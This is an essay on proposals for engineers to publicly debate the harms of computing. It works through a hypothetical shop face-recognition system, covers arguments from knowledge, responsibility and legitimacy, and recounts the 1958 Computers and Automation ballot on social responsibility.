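# Public debate among engineers about the harms of computing

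## What would it mean for engineers to debate the harms of their work in public?

When engineers publicly debate the harms of computing, they argue about the effects of the systems they build, in a discussion that is open to colleagues beyond a single team and on record for outsiders. "Engineer" here means anyone who designs, builds, researches or maintains computing systems for a living, and "practitioner" means the same. People in computing have proposed such debate since the 1950s, but the idea has no founding text. Professional societies, philosophers, researchers and employees have proposed versions that differ on how much a debate should be able to decide.

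Worry about computers is older than the proposals. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (Connolly, 2024) traces it to 1946, when the public first saw ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Some insiders shared this worry. Norbert Wiener, whose work on automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to shape computer science, published a best-selling book in 1950 that warned about machines that tend to remove human control. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published a book criticizing artificial intelligence in 1976. But each man was addressing readers on his own, and a debate needs colleagues who respond.

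### A camera that recognises faces

Suppose a company sells security cameras to shops, and a supermarket chain asks it to add face recognition. Staff would upload photographs of people they suspect of theft, and the system would alert a guard whenever one of those people came in. The company gives the job to a team of eight.

The team has to discuss some ordinary engineering questions. Say a shop has 2,000 visitors a day, one of them is on the list, and the software wrongly matches one innocent visitor in every thousand. The company could truthfully advertise that software as 99.9 percent accurate, but the guard would get about three alerts a day, and two of them would point at the wrong person.

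Better matching would cut the false alarms, but it wouldn't settle who may add a face to the list, what evidence they need, how a person gets off it, or whether the chain may share it with other shops. It also wouldn't settle whether shops should scan faces at all, when finding the one person on the list means scanning the other 1,999 visitors.

### Four features

The debate is among practitioners, including some from outside the team. Unlike the eight people on the camera project, someone at another firm who once built a similar system doesn't have the project's deadline or customer to worry about, and may know how shops ended up using it. *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, argues that researchers' close knowledge of their own methods puts them in a unique position to tell the public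 where those methods stop working. It also argues that a group is more likely to notice its mistaken assumptions when its members differ in discipline, background and location. This supports bringing in more engineers, but it also gives reason to doubt a debate among engineers alone.

Engineers would debate whether and how to build something, as well as whether it works. O'Connell and Herkert's *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics* recounts two cases that show the difference. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating patients, and misplaced faith in its software led to serious injuries and deaths. Everyone could agree that this was a failure. The :CueCat was a hand-held scanner that read bar codes in magazines and opened the matching web page. It worked, but critics objected that each scanner carried a unique code that could be used to track its owner, which isn't the kind of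 problem an ordinary bug report covers.

Ethicists distinguish "microethics", which covers the conduct of individual engineers and relations inside the profession, from "macroethics", which covers the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. Whether an engineer may hide the false-match rate from the supermarket is a microethical question, while whether supermarkets should keep lists of faces is a macroethical one. The proposals are mostly for engineers to debate macroethical questions. O'Connell and Herkert cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, who complained that engineering ethics dwelt on personal dilemmas and neglected "the difficult work of defining what the crucial choices are".

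The camera team has to decide how long a face stays on the list by default, and that default will apply in every shop whose manager never changes it. An engineer might reply that the customer makes the crucial choices and the team only supplies a tool. The National Academies' answer is an analogy with a restaurant menu, where somebody has to choose the order of the dishes, the order affects what people eat, and no order favours health and profit equally unless the two coincide.

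Connolly adds an argument that starts from Winner's best-known example, the low bridges that Robert Moses built over New York parkways. According to Winner, they kept buses, and so poorer Black residents, away from public beaches. Historians have disputed this story, but Connolly's argument doesn't depend on it. To bar people from a beach openly, a city would have needed bylaws, police and probably a court fight, with discussion at each stage. A low bridge can keep people out without any of these steps, and so can a shared list of faces that quietly bars someone from every supermarket in town.

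A debate can be more or less public, depending on who can listen. Connolly sorts the reflective side of academic computing into internal self-critique and outward-facing work, such as teaching, talks for non-specialists and political activism. Public debate among engineers belongs partly to each, since insiders do the arguing and outsiders can follow it. A company-wide mailing list reaches colleagues beyond the camera team but does not meet the definition unless the company publishes some record of the exchange. The company will not want competitors to read its plans, so its engineers could instead argue about face recognition in shops generally, leaving out the chain's name and the matching code, though they would lose some useful detail.

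The proposals differ most over what should happen after a debate. The outcome might have no consequences, managers might have to answer it in writing, or the feature might be delayed until someone has dealt with the objections. The definition does not require a result, because a debate can be public without binding anybody. But timing matters, because "deliberation" means discussion in which people give reasons, answer objections and may change their minds before a decision. Engineers who debate the cameras after they are installed in 400 shops are no longer deliberating about that product, though they can still have a useful argument about the next one.

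### Whistleblowing, codes, ethics review and public consultation

In the camera case, a public debate might begin when one of the eight asks, on a forum that engineers from many firms read, whether shop cameras should recognise faces and, if so, under what limits. An engineer elsewhere reports that her customers began swapping lists within months. Another answers that shop workers face assaults from the same few people, and that a warning at the door protects them. A third estimates how many false alarms there would be and suggests limiting the list to people whom a court has banned from the shop. The exchange stays online, where a journalist or a shopper can read it, though the company may ignore it.

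Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, often outside the normal chain of command. Suppose the company has told a regulator that the system deletes the faces of unlisted shoppers within seconds, and an engineer discovers that it keeps them for a month. If she sends the regulator the proof, she reveals a hidden fact, possibly in confidence, and does not need anyone to argue with her. Debate does not require wrongdoing, since the camera system could be lawful, honestly described and still a bad idea. But an engineer who has nowhere to raise a doubt openly may see disclosure as her only remaining option, with whatever protection whistleblower laws give her.

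A code of ethics is a professional society's written statement of its members' duties, which typically include avoiding harm and respecting privacy. In the camera case, both sides could quote such a code, one on behalf of the threatened shop worker and the other on behalf of the scanned shopper. Connolly repeats a warning from computer ethics that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement. A code gives the people in a debate some shared premises, but they must still decide how to weigh a guard's safety against the privacy of 1,999 strangers.

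If appointed ethicists reviewed the feature, the team would fill in a form and send it to a small board, perhaps a philosopher, a lawyer and a senior manager. The board might approve the feature on condition that shops put up signs and delete old entries. The engineers would supply facts, and the board would decide. O'Connell and Herkert warn that when people in computing leave the choice of problems to outsiders, the outsiders may miss issues that only show up in practice, a danger they call "disciplinary drift". A board might never think to ask about the default settings, for example. But a board can have training and time that the team lacks, and the company can give it the power to stop a project, which few forums have.

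Consulting the lay public would mean putting the question to shoppers, shop workers and people whom guards have wrongly stopped, through a survey, a hearing or a panel. These people bear the harm and know things about it that no engineer does. But they are unlikely to know how the error rate changes with poor lighting, or that the software could run without storing unlisted faces. Engineers who debate in public can tell them such facts but cannot speak for them, so a company would be wrong to cite a lively argument among its engineers as proof that it had listened to the public.

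### What people have proposed

The proposals fall into roughly six kinds:

- A magazine or conference gives space to arguments about harm, an idea that one computing magazine put to a ballot of its readers in 1958.
- A professional society keeps a standing forum where members argue about ethical questions; the International Federation for Information Processing, which unites computing societies from many countries, calls such forums "spaces for discussion".
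- The committees that write shared technical standards argue about harms in the open, before companies build products to the standard.
- Researchers discuss possible harms in the same papers that announce their results, often in a passage called a "broader-impact statement".
- Employers protect staff who question the purpose or effects of a product.
- Teachers have computing students argue about cases like the shop camera as part of their course.

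Some public debate of this kind already exists. O'Connell and Herkert cite the online forum on computer risks run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international computing society, as a sign that the field can connect its technical work to everyday consequences.

### No licence, and usually an employer

Doctors and lawyers also argue about the ethics of their work, but they do so inside professions that control who may practise. A licence, which a government agency issues, gives a person legal authority to work in an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the share of American workers with a licence at 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8 percent in legal occupations. In computer and mathematical occupations it is 6.4 percent. (The health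 and legal groups include technicians and legal assistants, so the shares for doctors and lawyers alone must be higher.)

Attempts to license software engineers in the United States have drawn little interest. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license them, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). A national software engineering exam followed in 2013. In five sittings, 81 candidates had taken it when NCEES, the council that sets engineering licence exams, decided to end it after April 2019.

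Britain's professional body for information technology, BCS, is still pressing for something similar. Its report *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) asks the government to require professional registration, with a code of conduct attached, for every public-sector technology job. In a survey BCS commissioned for the report, 85 percent of 2,202 British adults agreed that practitioners whose systems affect the public should have to join a register, "like doctors or lawyers". BCS has a stake in the answer because it runs such a register, and people readily agree with a proposal that sounds like extra safety. But the demand also responds to the recent Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran British post offices. In BCS's *Learning from the Post Office Horizon IT scandal*, BCS president Alastair Revell concludes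 that computing "can't be a wild west profession anymore".

Because engineers in computing don't need a licence, an engineer on the camera team who refuses to build the feature cannot tell her manager that she would lose the right to practise by building it, and the manager can lawfully give the work to almost anyone else. No professional body can settle the matter for the whole field either, because a society's rules bind only those who choose to join. Public debate may be the nearest thing computing has to a collective position, though no engineer has to take part.

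Most practitioners are employees as well. In the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 80.7 percent of professional developers said they had full-time jobs and 17.9 percent said they worked as contractors or freelancers, with some choosing both. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 12 percent of American lawyers as self-employed in 2024. Many doctors and lawyers have employers too, but they also owe duties to a patient or client whom they usually meet. The shopper whose face the camera scans is neither the engineer's client nor her employer, and will probably never learn who the engineer is.

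No one engineer builds the whole system, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* says that software development is usually collaborative. On the camera team, one person writes the matching code, another the alerts and a third the storage, while a product manager talks to the supermarket. If a guard stops the wrong shopper, each of the eight can accurately say that they built only a part. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands": when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

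## Why should engineers hold this debate instead of leaving it to others?

Advocates of debate among engineers give three main reasons for not leaving it to a regulator, a court or an ethics board, even when no one on a team built the whole system, as with the camera team. Engineers know things early that outsiders don't, they share responsibility for what they build, and technical decisions that affect many people need open discussion to have any authority. These reasons don't all support the same kind of debate, and the one about authority arguably counts against a debate that only engineers attend.

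### Knowing early

The argument from knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. A design is easiest to change before people have come to depend on it.
2. At that stage, hardly anyone outside the team knows enough about the design to see what harm it might do.
3. Each engineer knows only part of the picture.
4. So engineers should pool what they know early, and do it where outsiders can follow.

A harmful design is clearly easier to fix before launch than after. At that stage, the camera team can change a setting so that faces drop off the list after 30 days. Two years after launch, 400 shops have trained their guards to use permanent lists, and some managers have sent other chains copies that the company can't recall.

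Engineering failures support the claim that knowledge is scattered. Richard Devon's *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology* discusses the walkway that failed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The original design was very hard to build, largely because nobody had consulted the construction engineers at the start, and nobody checked the bad design change that followed. Engineers at a subcontractor on the DC-10 airliner had concerns about the aircraft but no legal way to report them to the aviation regulator.

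The weak point is the assumption that engineers can see harm early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Insiders face this dilemma too, since nobody on the camera team can know what guards will be doing with the alerts in three years.

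Engineers may also know less than outsiders about how people will use a product. Devon notes that employers usually pay experts for technical knowledge and seldom ask them about its social context. Winner (2002) observes in *Design as an Arena of Choice* that engineers and social scientists seldom find ways to share what they know, though each could fill some of the gaps in the other's knowledge.

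Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. An early debate can therefore help identify choices that will be hard to undo. Engineers are well placed to do this, though they may be poor at forecasting how guards will behave. For example, a company can easily extend the expiry date of a list, but it can hardly recall a list that shops have already exported. However, one expert witness could tell an ethics board this. The argument from knowledge supports holding a debate only when several people hold the relevant facts, or when they disagree about them.

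### Who answers for what many people built

The argument from responsibility is that people should answer for the harm they cause. Engineers cause some of the harm that computing does, so they should answer for it, starting with an open discussion. The problem of many hands complicates this argument, because when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to determine how much responsibility each of them bears.

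Suppose a face-recognition system leads a supermarket guard to stop the wrong shopper, who breaks a wrist in the struggle. One engineer tuned the matching code on clear photographs because those were the ones she had. Another left the match score off the alert screen to keep it simple, trusting that the matches would be good. A third stored faces indefinitely because the supermarket hadn't asked for a limit. The product manager truthfully advertised 99.9 percent accuracy.

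Part of the problem is that outsiders can't tell who did what, and better records would help. But even with perfect records, each contribution may look too small or too reasonable to deserve blame for a broken wrist. According to Michael Davis's *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010), the name "many hands" seems to come from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about government officials.

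Swierstra and Jelsma (2006), in *Responsibility without moralism*, ask how far engineers can be responsible in normal practice, rather than in rare cases of whistleblowing. They start from four conditions for blaming someone that are accepted in ethics and common sense. The person must have been rational, done the thing, acted freely, and been able to foresee the consequences.

Engineers are rational, but so many people contribute to a technology that it is hard to tell who did what, employers and funders narrow the choices, and the effects of new technology are hard to predict. Swierstra and Jelsma conclude that normal practice seldom meets the conditions for holding individual engineers responsible. They use the word "moralism" for burdening individuals with demands they can't possibly meet. They also suspect that whistleblowing appeals to writers on engineering ethics because it fits the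 conditions unusually well: one identifiable engineer acts, and the result is fairly predictable. Lynch and Kline, in *Engineering practice and engineering ethics*, had already urged teachers to look at the small, routine steps that come before a disaster, so that engineers can act before heroism is needed.

Swierstra and Jelsma draw their evidence, set out at length in Hans Harbers's collection *Inside the Politics of Technology* (2005), from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. A physics group there had agreed to research laser enrichment of uranium with the enrichment company Urenco, although the university had declared that it would do no research with military applications. The contract caused a stir on campus and in the local press. The university's board responded with a project to encourage discussion of the social effects of research. The project included interviews with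 scientists, most of them engineers.

Many of the interviewees said that users decide what becomes of a technology. One said that "the need for money leaves little room for principles". Swierstra and Jelsma's chapter accepts much of this, but points out two inconsistencies. The engineers disclaimed harmful uses of their work while readily taking credit for good ones. They also insisted on scientifically relevant work when they dealt with companies, so they had some power to refuse a project, and could have used it on moral grounds as well. (Studies of software developers describe similar ways of passing responsibility along.)

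The same chapter describes a Twente group that made biodegradable materials for medical use and also wanted to make biodegradable packaging. A large chemical company declined to support the work, but the university's research programme agreed to fund it on condition that the group critically assess the technological, social and political implications of its material. The group did so after the first year of research and was shocked by the results. It had assumed that the environment needed such a plastic, but the policy literature set biodegradable plastics against recycling and reuse, and the Dutch national environment plans didn't mention them at all.

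The engineers then changed the design to make the plastic compostable, so that it would fit the way Dutch cities were starting to process household waste. They arranged tests with Wageningen Agricultural University and looked to small firms making products such as waste bags instead of large firms making bulk plastic.

Swierstra and Jelsma conclude from this that organisations can make it possible for individuals to act responsibly by changing their rules. The people who change such rules are usually senior to the engineers, but engineers can press them to do it. The chapter calls this a "second-order responsibility", a duty to work for conditions in which individual engineers can act responsibly.

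One plastics project without a comparison group is weak evidence for a general claim, and a university funding programme is very different from a company selling cameras. The engineers also had a commercial reason to find out whether anyone wanted their plastic. Still, once a funder asked for it, the same people did work that engineers at their university had called impractical or impossible.

Davis argues instead that the four conditions are reasons for or against holding someone responsible, and that none is strictly necessary. A careful driver who hits a cat that ran out between parked cars is not at fault, but he should still stop and see what he can do. Sharing responsibility also doesn't always reduce it. Eight people can split a fine eight ways, but each still owes a full explanation of his or her own part.

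Davis thinks engineers can also take responsibility before anyone has proved that they caused the harm. His example is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose accidents investigators traced to several faults, including two significant coding errors, a faulty switch and inadequate testing. Davis thinks engineers owed an investigation before they knew whose fault it was, and he presents the manufacturer's inquiry as an example of engineers doing what they take for granted. This is generous to the manufacturer, because Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's detailed 1993 study of the accidents found that the company had at first told hospitals that its machine could not have given an overdose.

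Davis's view also depends on engineers sharing professional standards. An engineer who hears "if you don't build it, someone else will" can then answer that no ethical engineer would. That answer works less well in computing, where engineers have no licence to lose. Davis mentions programmers who call themselves artists rather than engineers as an example of technologists who avoid such responsibilities.

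Both accounts lead to a better argument than the one about blame. Rules and shared standards largely determine whether an individual engineer can act responsibly. Engineers can influence these, but seldom alone, so they have reason to work out together which rules to ask for. This argument holds even if nobody can say who caused the broken wrist, but its strength depends on how much influence engineers actually have. At Twente, the rules changed after a public row.

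### A fair say

The argument from legitimacy concerns the authority of a decision, which is a separate matter from whether the decision is wise:

1. A rule that binds people has authority only if they had a fair say in it.
2. Some designs work like rules.
3. Companies usually settle those designs without giving the people affected a say.
4. So engineers, who are present when it happens, should open the discussion.

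The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known defence of the claim about authority, in works including *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). In his view, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a free discussion. Anyone able to take part in such a discussion may join, question any claim and express any need, and nobody pressures others into silence. This is procedural ethics, in which a norm gets its authority from the process rather than from the wisdom of whoever wrote it. The International Federation for Information Processing has drawn on Habermas to argue for spaces for discussion.

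A debate among the camera engineers would fail his test, because the shoppers aren't there and an employer can punish the engineers for what they say. Every real discussion falls short of the ideal in some way, but excluding the people whose faces the system scans is a large failure. Procedural ethics therefore gives a stronger reason to invite shoppers than to ask engineers to talk to one another.

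The comparison between designs and rules comes from Winner. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) quotes his remark that innovations are "similar to legislative acts" in setting up a lasting framework for public life. His complaint about personal dilemmas reflects the same thinking. In "Engineering Ethics and Political Imagination" (1990), he wrote that responsibility takes more than "leading a decent, honest, truthful life" and more than choosing wisely when a choice suddenly arises. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reproduces the passage.

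Winner doubted that people had anywhere to work out the larger choices together. In a 1992 article, quoted at length in The Frailest Thing's *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities*, he describes designers calling in philosophers late as "values experts", much as they might order a laboratory test. Such experts like to write that "we" must decide, and Winner replied that this "we" may not exist. Pesch's *Engineers and active responsibility* finds a similar gap in engineering. It argues that engineers lack their own institution for reflecting on the values in their designs and borrow from the market, science and the state. Pesch calls for "accountability forums" to guide their reflection.

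Devon proposes studying the arrangements themselves, under the name "social ethics of technology". He would ask "who is at the table and what is on the table", and he favours two values, cognizance and inclusion. Cognizance means understanding a technology's implications as fully as possible, and inclusion means having the right people take part. Inclusion helps cognizance because different people bring different information. On this view, engineers from other firms would improve a debate among the camera team, and shop workers and shoppers would improve it further.

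Engineers therefore have a modest but useful role. Shoppers can't ask for a say in how long the system keeps faces if they don't know that someone is deciding this. When engineers debate the question publicly, shoppers can learn that the choice exists and roughly what the options are. This gives the people affected a chance to demand a part in the eventual decision, though it doesn't make that decision legitimate.

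### Do groups judge better?

Supporters of debate also tend to assume that engineers will judge better together than alone. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, supports them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge independently has the same chance, above one half, of finding the right one. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of eleven and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

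The theorem also implies that a group can make a common error worse. If each of the eleven is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time.

Engineers are unlikely to judge independently, because many of them took similar courses, read the same forums and work for companies that profit from similar products. Suppose each engineer has a 70 percent chance of being right on three quarters of questions, but only a 30 percent chance on the rest, where the whole industry gains from the wrong answer. Each engineer is then right 60 percent of the time overall, and a majority of eleven is right only 71 percent of the time. Adding more engineers can't raise that above 75 percent, because the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong on the questions where incentives mislead most of its members.

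And some of the camera questions, such as whether catching a thief justifies scanning 1,999 other people, may have no right answer in Condorcet's sense, though the question of the false-match rate does.

The theorem is about voting, whereas a debate lets people exchange facts first. Exchanging facts should help, but groups often do it badly. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member received only part of the information, so the best candidate looked weak until members combined what they knew. Psychologists call this set-up a "hidden profile". Fewer than one in four of these groups chose the best candidate. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies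 in 2012 and found that members talked mostly about what everyone already knew, and that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information.

This could easily happen to the camera team. All eight members know that the supermarket is a big customer and that the demonstration went well. Only one has noticed that the test photographs contained few dark-skinned faces, and only one other knows that managers can export the list. If each assumes that what they know is minor, the team may never put the two facts together.

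Discussion can also push people who already agree toward a more extreme view, an effect called group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of residents in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, and opinions within the groups grew more alike. A forum made up only of face recognition enthusiasts, or only of critics, might also become more extreme. But the political scientist James Fishkin, who organises discussions with mixed groups, balanced briefing papers and trained moderators, has found that these groups don't regularly polarise. The format therefore matters, and it probably helps if engineers write down their own views before they hear anyone else's, and if some of them work outside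 the industry.

### "I'm just an engineer"

*Data Science as Political Action* (2018) describes this reply as a common attitude among engineers. There is a decent case for it, since customers, courts and legislatures exist to settle what shops may do, and a programmer's opinion about theft carries no more weight than a shopper's. The engineer and writer Samuel Florman, whom Davis quotes, added that someone designing a transit line can't also be an expert in acoustics, urban planning and woodland birds, and won't do his best work if he worries about the consequences of everything he does.

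But engineers make political choices in their work even when they stay out of politics. *Technology Ethics in Action* gives the example of traffic engineers, who can't set the timing of streetlights without deciding whose interests come first. Davis adds that employers hire engineers for their judgement; if there were only one way to do the job, a technician could do it. Florman's point about birds actually supports debate, since no engineer has to know everything if a colleague who knows about birds can object.

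Some engineers also complain that "ethics" is a polite name for someone else's politics. When the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed a discussion among ethics experts in 1996, readers wrote in to say that two of the experts had "confused a political stance with ethics" by opposing work on weapons and even on a county jail. Devon thinks the letter writers were defending ethical positions of their own, and that people who work on technology should expect such differences and find ways to handle them. A debate in which weapons engineers can defend their work partly answers the complaint, provided the organisers haven't decided the answer beforehand.

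### Neutral tools and unforeseeable effects

The code that matches a suspected thief could also find a lost child, so perhaps the blame belongs to whoever misuses it. In 2010 Davis wrote that he was still looking for a contemporary thinker who endorsed this argument from neutrality. The philosopher Joseph Pitt endorsed it a few years later, arguing that only people, not objects, have values. He added that even if objects did have values, so many people shape an object that no one could say whose values it contained.

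In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) defends the opposite view, that technical things can embody "specific forms of power and authority". Engineers don't need to settle this dispute before they debate the harms of computing, because both sides can agree that designers' choices affect what users do. Managers will share lists more often if the camera software has an export button. Davis makes a similar point about scissors. Most scissors no longer have sharp tips, partly because good engineers design against misuse they can foresee.

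That reply assumes some foresight, which many engineers say they lack. The Twente interviewees gave five reasons: effects are too numerous and complex, they take too long to appear, good and bad ones come together, users determine them, and judging them is a matter of opinion. Swierstra and Jelsma answer that people can describe an effect in advance even if it accompanies others or they disagree about its value. Both authors grant that complexity, delay and unpredictable users are real obstacles.

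Yet the plastics group soon forecast oil prices and waste taxes when it needed to explain where its product would fit. Engineers will therefore make forecasts when they have a reason to. The example doesn't show that they forecast well, and these forecasts favoured the group's own plastic. *Regulation or responsibility* (2006) argues that engineers can get better at envisaging outcomes by developing their "moral imagination". *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) turns the idea into a method for technology companies, in which a team examines its assumptions about its product and lists what it still needs to find out. But nobody will foresee everything, and a debate that demanded certainty would block useful products along with harmful ones. Davis thinks honest ignorance can excuse an engineer from blame, but she still has to try to find out, and to explain afterwards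 what went wrong.

### No mandate, and perhaps no action

Nobody elected the engineers, and their employers profit from the products under discussion. If their forum could ban face recognition in shops, a few thousand programmers would overrule shop workers who want protection and a legislature that permits the cameras. Winner's complaint about "values experts" would apply to the engineers too.

Engineers need a mandate to decide for others but not to argue, so this objection only defeats proposals that would let them make such decisions. They also already exercise power. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) points out that they shape social and political institutions through design, and the engineer who decides how long a list lasts by default does so without asking the public. Open debate at least lets others see the choice. The case for including other people is much stronger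 when a proposal would let engineers delay or stop a product.

Devon describes Danish panels of lay people that consider subjects such as genetic engineering. Experts in the field cannot be members, but the panels call them as witnesses, question them and then send a report to parliament. A public debate among engineers could help such a panel choose its witnesses, and would show it where the experts disagree.

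Debate can also become a substitute for action. A company could host a lively forum, cite it whenever critics complained, and still ship the cameras on schedule, while the engineers who had argued there felt they had done their part. According to Swierstra and Jelsma's chapter, the university's board launched the Twente project for a similar reason, to neutralise the controversy over the uranium contract. But the project also led the university to add social criteria to its funding rules, which required the plastics group to assess its material to get the money.

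## What happened when computing professionals first tried it?

Early critics of computing worried most about military work, because armed forces paid for much of the field and nuclear war was the worst harm anyone could name. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener wrote a secret paper on prediction, which gunners needed because a shell takes several seconds to reach a moving bomber. Soon after the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy to help with guided missiles. Wiener refused in a letter, which *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels".

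Wiener wrote in a letter that scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information isn't always innocent. He thought guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, so he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. He said he was showing the letter to other scientists so they could make their own decisions. The same month, he withdrew from a conference on calculating machines that Harvard was holding with the Navy's support.

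Albert Einstein publicly praised Wiener's refusal to share the paper, but the refusal kept very little from the missile scientist. Wiener noted in his letter that the scientist could request the paper from the government, which owned it, and it came out as an ordinary book in 1949. Wiener had stayed out of the missile work and set an example for later refusers, but that work and military funding of computers both continued.

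### A magazine asks its readers

Edmund Berkeley wanted to start a debate that other people would join. He helped found the ACM in 1947 and left his job at an insurance company the next year, after it forbade him to work on preventing nuclear war even in his own time. In 1951 he started a trade magazine for the new computer field.

In January 1958 *Computers and Automation* printed a letter from Mrs. P. Cammer of Huntington, New York, who called it an outrage for anyone to work on bombs and "idiot missiles". Under the heading "Curse or Blessing?", Berkeley asked readers to vote by postcard on whether the magazine should argue about the social responsibility of computer scientists or stick to the technical side. Eight people had replied by mid-February, all in favour of discussing social responsibility, and in the April issue he suggested that this might indicate "a significant majority".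 One of the eight, Robert Huhn of Delaware, had asked the magazine to avoid rockets, missiles and H-bombs wherever it could.

By then the magazine had already gone the other way. In March it reprinted a warning by William Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, about automatic missile warning. His argument went roughly like this:

1. A missile with a hydrogen warhead reaches its target in less than half an hour.
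2. To deter an attack, a country must be able to fire back before the enemy's missiles land.
3. Nobody will have time to check whether the radar has seen a missile, a friendly aeroplane or a meteor, so a computer will in effect decide.
4. Equipment fails sooner or later, so a long enough period of tension will end in a war that nobody chose.

The last step is hard to dispute if the others hold. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false launch each year has about a 40 percent chance of at least one in 50 years. The third step is weaker, because a government can keep people in the decision even if it leaves them only minutes. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York, and nobody fired. Pickering was right that there would be false alarms, but so far he has been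 wrong that nobody would be there to question them.

Louis Sutro of Needham, Massachusetts, replied in the May issue of *Computers and Automation* that the facts didn't require such a bleak conclusion. He drew on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who thought that human intelligence had stopped evolving and that machines could amplify it. Sutro wrote that perhaps people couldn't avoid building unreliable controls for nuclear weapons and needed computing systems to help them.

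The same issue gave the results of a much larger ballot. In April the magazine had written to some 18,000 people in computing, mentioning its recent discussion of missiles and war and asking whether it should "discuss and argue" social responsibility or leave that to others and keep to technical subjects. In the same letter it asked recipients for an entry in a *Who's Who* of the field and offered a free picture book with a new subscription. In two weeks 365 people answered, but 148 of them ignored the ballot. Of the 217 who voted, 118 favored discussion, 83 favored keeping to technical subjects, and 16 gave other views. One reader telephoned to say he would have his laboratory at MIT cancel its subscription.

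By July, *Computers and Automation* had counted 410 responses: 245 for discussion, 138 against and 27 that only commented. The later total may include readers who had cut the ballot out of the magazine, who were probably more interested in the subject than people who received it by post. In September, the magazine reported little change, with about 250 for and 140 against.

### What so few votes can show

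In the first two weeks, 217 of the 18,000 people on the mailing list voted, or 1.2 percent, and 54 percent of them favoured discussion. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been nearly seven points, too wide to establish a majority. The voters also chose themselves, which could have skewed the result. If only 40 percent of the list had wanted discussion but had been twice as likely to vote as everyone else, about 57 percent of the votes would still have been in favour. The vote could also have understated support, if annoyed readers were the quickest to write.

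This doesn't show what computer people in general thought in 1958, but Berkeley announced that a majority of his readers favoured discussion. His better argument, in the same column, was that a magazine should raise an important subject even if hardly anyone votes for it.

The comments are more useful than the totals. David Macklin of Yonkers didn't believe that computers were worse than matches. Lawrence Wainwright of Encinitas, California, warned that polemics would irritate many subscribers and belonged in another kind of magazine. The chemist Linus Pauling, who was campaigning against nuclear tests, wrote that such discussion would help to solve "the great world problems". Kevin Cahill of Michigan wanted it to produce a practical code of ethics, and the ACM later adopted one.

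Neil Macdonald, the assistant editor, answered three critics at length in the May issue. One, Edward Jordan, had said that an occasional article was enough because such subjects attract too much emotion. Macdonald replied that a magazine should return to a subject as often as its urgency requires. Another, Carl Berkley, had said that computer scientists were no better qualified in social science than anyone else. Macdonald replied that a mathematician usually begins to do good work on a new problem after studying it for a few days. This was overconfident, because knowing probability helps someone estimate how often a radar will fail but is little help in predicting what a frightened general will do.

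Herbert Keller had said that computer scientists have only the responsibilities of all scientists and citizens. Macdonald answered him with a story. A stranger offers a locksmith a handsome fee to open a safe, but won't say whose it is and insists on blindfolding him. The locksmith reasons that the man would just hire someone else, and takes the job. After several years he gets the safe open, and the newspapers report that it held a guidance mechanism for weapons that can destroy any person or city in the world. Macdonald wrote that a locksmith has to make sure a customer has a right to the safe, and that a computer scientist who works on missile guidance has to judge the customer in the same way.

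The blindfold gives the story some of its force, but engineers who built missile guidance in 1958 knew who their customer was, and most thought the United States government had every right to defend itself. The article appeared on the same pages as job advertisements from Republic Aviation, whose products included missiles, and from a contractor on the Air Force's ballistic missile programme. Engineers would still have Macdonald's duty to ask questions, but they could ask them and still take the job.

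The ballot did change *Computers and Automation*, which announced in December that social responsibility was an "integral and important part" of its coverage. Berkeley had also asked 92 technical magazines for their policy, and he sorted 49 of the replies into 20 yes, 10 "essentially yes", 6 "essentially no" and 13 no. He counted generously; one "essentially yes" came from *Machine Design*, whose editor said that sticking to technical subjects was closer to his policy, though he wouldn't rule out other subjects.

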